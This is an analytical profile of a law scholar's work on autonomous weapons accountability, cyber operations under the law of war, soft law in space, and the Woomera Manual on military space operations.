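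The gap in responsibility that Beard describes already exists for mistakes by people, and autonomous weapons would widen it. In October 2015 an American gunship destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The gunship had a crew and a chain of command, but nobody faced criminal charges. The military disciplined 16 people and treated the attack as a series of unintentional errors. In 2016 the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed another approach, a system of "war torts" under which states would pay for serious harm by autonomous weapons whether or not anyone was at fault. Victims could then be compensated without anyone having to find a human judgment to examine. But states would have to agree to the system, and those building the weapons have little reason to do so.

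### The Pentagon's policy

The Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. The 2012 version, which Beard discusses, required that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It also required the people who authorize or operate them to act with "appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war. The directive predates his article, so he was picking up the government's language. The current version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced the 2012 version on January 25, 2023, and keeps both phrases. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the new version an inadequate response that did not radically change the old policy.

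The policy doesn't ban autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out. Nor does it require a human in the loop. The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes human judgment under the directive as broader involvement in how, when, where and why the military uses a weapon. A person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself.

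This is closer to Schmitt and Thurnher's position than to Beard's. It ties the weapon to human judgment, but possibly to a single judgment made well before anyone knows what the weapon will find. Whether that is enough depends on what "appropriate" means, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the word still lacks a clear definition.

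In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make the requirement more specific and write it into law through a draft defense bill. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and stop it, and the weapon would have to record the data and logic it used to select targets. The Pentagon would also have to log failures and near misses. The records would help with Beard's problem about states, because investigators could see why an aircraft mistook tractors for a convoy, but they would not show what any person expected. The same draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The House committee's version does less, mainly telling the Pentagon to update the directive. When the Arms Control Association reported on the two bills that summer, it was uncertain whether Congress would pass the Senate committee's rules.

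The military is meanwhile organizing itself to use these weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in early October 2026, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for working out the details (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### The UN talks

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, the year of Beard's article, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. At a session that ended in March 2026, several states pressed for binding language requiring "context-appropriate human judgment and control," according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). Other delegations disagreed sharply. Requiring "control" would go further than the American directive,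 which doesn't require manual control.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted treaty negotiations to start by the end of 2026. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed starting them before the existing convention's review conference in November. Stanciuc reports in *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (2026) that Russia blocked the proposal. The conference ended on November 21 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Activists also blamed the United States for weakening the text. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can stop an agreement. Any agreement they reach by 2028 will probably leave each government considerable room to decide how much human judgment is enough.

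## What did he build at Nebraska in cyber and space law?

Beard joined the University of Nebraska College of Law in 2011 as an assistant professor. According to Nebraska Law, he became an associate professor in 2017 and a full professor in 2024. He received a named chair that October, as Nebraska Law's *Beard named Robert and Joanne Berkshire Professor of Law* (2024) announced. He retired from teaching in December 2025 and is now professor emeritus.

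The program Beard joined had begun only in 2008, when the school started a master's degree (LL.M.) in space, cyber and telecommunications law. The school later used a NASA grant to add a concentration for students taking the basic law degree. Beard was co-director by 2020 and director by 2022, according to Hechler. The program's title now includes "National Security."

Many of the LL.M. students are military lawyers between postings. Schaefer counts more than 65 whom Beard taught, and more than two dozen graduates of the basic degree whom he helped become military lawyers. Schaefer writes that morning meetings at some of the leading military space and cyber law offices look like Nebraska reunions. Schaefer is a colleague writing a farewell, but the claim is plausible. According to Nebraska Law (2025), a lieutenant colonel with a Nebraska LL.M. moderated the panel on which Beard spoke at US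 Space Command's 2025 legal conference.

It is less certain whether Beard still runs the program. According to Schaefer's December 2025 notice, Beard "continues as director," and in July 2026 his faculty page still listed him as "a Director." But the page also described him as teaching months after he had stopped, so it may have been out of date.

### Legal phantoms

One of Beard's courses was called "International Cyber Security: Mischief, Crime and Warfare." In *Legal Phantoms in Cyberspace* (2014), Beard argues that governments and scholars are too quick to apply the law of war to hacking.

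Military organizations had begun to treat cyberspace as a domain of war alongside land, sea, air and space. Most academics thought the law of war should govern a cyber operation if its effects were damaging enough, so that a computer virus that wrecked a power station would be treated the same as a bomb that did so.

Beard thinks the analogy breaks down because the weapon and the target are both information. Somebody owns the launcher a missile comes from, but malicious code can run on thousands of computers whose owners know nothing about it. A spy who copies a file harms its owner but leaves the file in place, so it's hard to say what the spy has attacked. In the third part of *Legal Phantoms*, Beard treats this kind of exploitation as the clearest test of whether the law of war applies at all.

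Beard's "legal phantoms" are policy questions, crimes and technical problems that people mistake for problems in the law of war. The mistake is dangerous because the law of war lets soldiers do things police may not, such as hold prisoners without trial and kill enemy fighters who pose no immediate threat. Beard cites a warning from the International Committee of the Red Cross against applying these rules to situations short of war.

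### Estonia, 2007

His main example is Estonia, where a three-week wave of hostile traffic hit the websites of ministries, banks and newspapers in spring 2007, after the government moved a Soviet war memorial. Many people blamed Russia.

To respond with force under Article 51 of the UN Charter, Estonia would have had to show that it had suffered an armed attack and which state was responsible. Investigators traced the traffic to at least 177 other countries, mostly to machines in the West. Much of it came from botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. Even if investigators had found the person giving the orders, they would still have had to connect that person to a government.

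The rules for fighting a war would have been no easier to apply. An object that makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action can become a lawful target, but the objects here were ordinary computers, many in friendly countries.

Estonia never told the UN Security Council that it had suffered an armed attack, and it treated the episode mainly as a crime. Prosecutors won one conviction, of an Estonian citizen. An Estonian official later called the episode "a mass cyber riot." Beard thinks the government classified the episode correctly.

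By 2014 no state had invoked self-defense in response to a cyber operation alone, although such operations were not new. According to a former US Air Force secretary, software sabotaged by the CIA blew up a Soviet gas pipeline in Siberia in 1982. Beard reads the states' restraint as evidence that they see the legal difficulties. He admits that they may have had other reasons, such as hiding their cyber weapons and weaknesses. This is a serious qualification, because a government that keeps quiet to protect a secret has not expressed a view about the law.

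Attribution has also improved. In February 2018 the United States and Britain publicly blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, malicious software that had spread from Ukraine the year before and cost companies billions of dollars. So anonymity is less of an obstacle than Beard expected, at least when governments with good intelligence investigate large operations. But the United States responded with sanctions and did not call NotPetya an armed attack, which fits his account of how states behave.

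Pearsall (2025), in *Keyboard Warriors*, disagrees with Beard and argues that cyber and electromagnetic operations should share a legal framework because they have the same basic attributes and battlefield effects. He thinks the law on cyberattacks will remain a gray zone until states adopt one. Beard had separated the two in 2014, arguing that a weapon emitting electromagnetic energy uses a physical force and computer code does not. Pearsall's approach would give commanders clearer rules for a war already under way, when they know who the enemy is. It would help much less with a case like Estonia, where nobody could establish who was responsible or whether there was a war.

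### The Outer Space Treaty

Space at least has the Outer Space Treaty, which came into force in October 1967. All the major spacefaring nations have joined it. The treaty bars states from claiming sovereignty over space or the Moon and from putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit. It also requires them to show "due regard" for one another's interests. A state that expects another's activity to cause harmful interference may ask for consultations.

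The treaty refers to "peaceful purposes," but under the prevailing interpretation, military activity is peaceful as long as it isn't aggressive. The treaty doesn't ban conventional weapons in orbit or missiles fired at satellites from the ground. Four more treaties followed, covering the rescue of astronauts, liability for damage, the registration of spacecraft, and activities on the Moon. The last, from 1979, has fewer than twenty parties, and states have not agreed on a binding multilateral space treaty since.

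Instead they have used soft law, meaning codes, guidelines and principles that states endorse without being legally bound by them.

### The European code

In January 2007 China tested an anti-satellite weapon by destroying one of its own aging weather satellites. In 2008 the fragments made up more than a quarter of all catalogued objects in low Earth orbit. The European Union proposed a voluntary code of conduct for space in December 2008. Meyer (2014), in *The Diplomacy of Space Security*, thinks the United States may also have prompted the proposal by destroying a satellite earlier that year.

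Under the code, states would notify one another of launches and risky maneuvers and share information about their space policies, including security policies. They would also try to minimize "harmful interference" with other countries' activities.

*Softly, Softly Catchee Monkey* makes a good case for codes like this, arguing that informal methods have produced real progress in space law where treaty-making had become too slow. Beard (2017), in *Soft Law's Failure on the Horizon*, treats this argument fairly and supplies some of its best examples. The ban on claiming sovereignty in space began as a non-binding UN resolution in 1961 and became binding six years later. Another non-binding text, from 1992, helped settle whether a state whose satellite crashes must pay for the search and cleanup. The United States also wrote the UN's voluntary principles on photographing the Earth from space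 into its licensing rules for private operators.

Beard does accept some soft law in space. He admires the debris guidelines that national space agencies drew up among themselves, which cover how to stop old rockets from exploding and how to move dead satellites out of busy orbits. Specialists wrote them from experience, and many countries have since made them part of national law. He calls this "bottom-up" soft law and contrasts it with codes that diplomats negotiate from the top down.

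### Why Beard opposed it

Beard had made an early version of his case at a space congress in *"Soft Law" as an Impediment to the Regulation of Space Activities* (2014). He thinks soft law is a poor tool for controlling weapons. Rivals who fear each other will hold back only if they can recognize cheating, so an arms control agreement has to define it precisely. The code mentioned harmful interference in five places but never defined it. Dazzling a satellite with a laser for ten seconds or flying close to it might count. The convention was at least binding, whereas a voluntary code doesn't even have an agreed set of legal rules for settling what an unclear phrase means.

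Joining a binding treaty also shows rivals that a government probably intends to comply, because getting a legislature's approval is slow and difficult, while signing a code takes very little effort. The treaty obligation then survives a change of government.

His most original objection is that a voluntary code would constrain democracies more than dictatorships. In 2014 the X-37B, a secretive American space plane, finished 674 days in orbit. Russian and Chinese observers suspected it of being a weapon. If the United States had signed the code, Congress, newspapers and campaigners could have accused the government of violating its spirit, even though the code wasn't legally binding. A Chinese or Russian program would face little such criticism at home. Beard concedes that some American fears on this point were overstated. Public scrutiny also helps democracies, because it is one reason other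 countries believe their promises.

Russia and China weren't going to sign the code anyway. They preferred their own draft treaty against placing weapons in space, which didn't cover missiles fired from the ground. Brazil, India and South Africa also wanted a binding agreement, and several governments resented Europe for consulting them late. A meeting of 109 states in 2015 ended with still no timetable for finishing the code.

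Some states objected that the code recognized a right of self-defense, which they saw as an indirect way to allow weapons in space. Krepon, one of the code's main supporters, finds this objection baffling in *How Much Longer for a Space Code of Conduct?* because the right of self-defense is basic to international law. Beard agreed with Krepon on little else about the code, but he also thought the United States could not sign it without such a clause.

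Beard wanted a narrow, binding treaty banning anti-satellite weapons tests that create debris. Destroying one large satellite can produce as much debris as seventy or eighty years of ordinary, careful activity in space. Such tests are easy to define and detect. The treaty could apply only above a certain altitude, so that countries could keep testing missile defenses lower down, where debris soon falls back to Earth. He pointed out that the superpowers did something similar in 1963, when they banned nuclear tests in space a year after an American nuclear explosion disabled seven satellites.

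A treaty needs 67 votes in the US Senate, and 37 senators had attacked even the voluntary code as a danger to military programs. In 2014 Senator David Vitter warned the State Department against a mere moratorium on testing. Beard argues that the code was using up diplomatic effort that could have gone into a treaty, and the Obama administration did tell Vitter that it was focused on the code and had no plans to propose a moratorium. But abandoning the code would not have produced the votes for a treaty.

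### The moratorium he liked

In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles and invited other countries to do the same. Other governments followed, and 155 countries voted for a supporting resolution at the UN General Assembly, though Russia and China did not. The promise is not legally binding, but Beard praised it warmly to Hechler.

This looks inconsistent, particularly since he told Hechler in the same interview, "I hate the word norm." He dislikes the word because lawyers sometimes use it for a binding rule, while campaigners use it for a rule they want to exist. Codes of conduct can cause the same confusion, and in his view they can become "the worst kind of 'gentlemen's agreements'" because they look binding when they aren't.

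In the American announcement, one government said it would stop a specific act, the one Beard had wanted to ban in 2017. The announcement was not a treaty, but he thought the UN vote might help clarify what "due regard" means in the Outer Space Treaty and prepare for a binding agreement.

By Beard's own earlier standards, the pledge still has weaknesses. A later president can withdraw it, and two of the countries that matter most have not joined. It also gives supporters of soft law a good argument, since it won wide support within months, while negotiations on the treaty Beard wanted never began. The need for restraint had grown since 2017, when he wrote that Russia, China and the United States seemed to have little interest in further destructive tests, but that others, including India, might want them. India destroyed a satellite in 2019, and Russia destroyed one in November 2021.

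### Making the Woomera Manual

Beard's largest project was *The Woomera Manual on the International Law of Military Space Activities and Operations*, which sets out the law for peacetime, crises and war. Woomera is a township in South Australia from which Australia launched its first satellite in 1967. Four universities founded the project in 2018: Nebraska, Adelaide, the University of New South Wales in Canberra, and Exeter in Britain. Michael Schmitt, who had defended autonomous weapons against criticism from Human Rights Watch, was a founding leader. The founders planned to finish the manual in 2020, according to the University of Nebraska-Lincoln's *Legal experts* (2018).

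The manual on military space operations took until 2024. Legal and technical experts met in a series of workshops to draft it, including one in Nebraska in 2019. Hechler counts four workshops, but Ediger's *International manual on military space operations published by Oxford University Press* (2024) and the University of Nebraska-Lincoln's *Nebraska Law played key role in developing first-of-its-kind space manual* (2024) both report five. Hechler wrote a year earlier, so there may have been another meeting, or the sources may count differently. More than a dozen Nebraska students did research and editing.

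The editors then sent their draft to governments through the Dutch foreign ministry. They met representatives of 24 states in The Hague from June 1 to 3, 2022, as Nebraska Law's *Beard and Natvig, '23, Attend Woomera Manual State Engagement at The Hague* (2022) reports. Jon Natvig, a Nebraska student, kept the official record. The editors revised the manuscript after hearing the comments, and Oxford University Press published it in 2024.

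When the project began, Beard placed it in the tradition of earlier expert manuals, including the two Tallinn Manuals on cyber operations. By 2023 he was stressing a difference, telling Hechler that other manuals had relied on experts' opinions, whereas this one rested on what states say and do, because "it's states that ultimately make international law." The contrast is probably a matter of degree, since the Tallinn experts also said they were stating existing law and consulted governments in The Hague before their second edition. But the focus on states did require Beard's team to search old files for the negotiating history of a 1960s treaty and for policy statements that few scholars had read.

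### The silence of states

Relying on state practice is difficult if states don't say what they think the law is. In 2018 France complained that a Russian satellite had come too close to a French one, and called this "unfriendly." Two years later the United States called another Russian approach "irresponsible," but neither government said that Russia had broken the law.

Beard told the diplomats in The Hague that if none of them ever invoked the Outer Space Treaty, bad behavior would seem to be gaining legitimacy. "Oh the backlash!" he recalled. The diplomats replied that a government might be protecting classified information or might prefer to raise the matter somewhere else. They also didn't want to set a precedent, though Beard thought their silence set one too.

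The diplomats' position has some legal support. In 2018 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, concluded that a state's failure to react can be evidence that it accepts a practice as law, but only if the state was in a position to react and the circumstances called for it. A government that would have to reveal a secret sensor to prove its complaint might reasonably say that the circumstances didn't call for a reaction. But Beard seems right about the politics. If all governments avoid the word "illegal" because someone might later use it against them, nobody will find out where the limits are.

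His view here is in slight tension with *Legal Phantoms*, which calls states' reluctance to apply the law of war to hacking "prudent." The best defense is that states were declining to stretch rules written for physical weapons to cover cyberspace, whereas in orbit they are declining to use a treaty written for space.

### Who may use the Moon?

The editors had to deal with disagreements among states, including one over the word "use" in Article I of the Outer Space Treaty, which makes outer space free for exploration and use by all states. Beard said there was "great disagreement" at The Hague about whether this freedom includes exploiting resources, such as ice on the Moon that a future base might turn into rocket fuel.

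One side can compare space to the high seas, where nobody owns the water but a crew owns the fish it catches. The United States takes roughly this position, and since 2015 its law has let American companies own what they extract. The other side can cite Article II, which forbids national appropriation of space by any means, including "use." Mining and selling the ice looks a lot like appropriation, especially if it is scarce.

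Beard told Hechler that "you can make good arguments either way," and Hechler reports that the manual reflects the states' differing opinions on such questions. If state practice makes the law and states are divided, an editor who chose one side would be doing what Beard criticizes other scholars for. This leaves a military lawyer who has to advise a commander the same day without a settled rule, though the lawyer can learn from the manual which positions are respectable and who is likely to object.

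### Reception

Much of the early praise came from people close to Beard or the project. Eric Jensen, a law professor who had known Beard since their time as Army lawyers, predicted before publication that the manual would become "THE resource on space law." Just Security's 2024 podcast *A New Guide to International Law and Military Activities in Outer Space* introduces the manual as the first comprehensive and detailed account of how international law applies to military operations in space. The podcast features Beard and his fellow editor, David Koplow of Georgetown.

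Whether the Woomera Manual was first depends on what one counts, because McGill University in Montreal had published the rules of its own manual on military uses of space in 2022. The McGill manual covers peacetime, including periods of tension, but not armed conflict. The Woomera Manual also covers war, where a lawyer has to ask, for instance, whether destroying a satellite that serves both an army and civilian hospitals would satisfy distinction and proportionality. A government lawyer working on peacetime questions could sensibly consult both. Relations between the rival projects seem to have been polite, since Beard presented the Woomera Manual to a McGill course in October 2023.

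The manual represents the views of states only to a limited extent. The twenty-four governments that commented in The Hague are a small minority of the Outer Space Treaty's parties, and they spoke on condition that nobody attribute their comments, so readers can't tell which government pressed for which change. The four founding universities are all in the United States, Britain and Australia, which are close military allies. A Russian or Chinese lawyer would have some reason to ask whether the editors found those allies' state practice easier to collect than that of other countries.

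It's harder to tell how much governments use the manual. In 2025 Beard spoke on a Space Command panel about applying the law of armed conflict to space operations, which is the manual's subject. That shows the military lawyers he wrote it for, some of whom he had taught, were paying attention to him, but not that their governments have adopted its conclusions.
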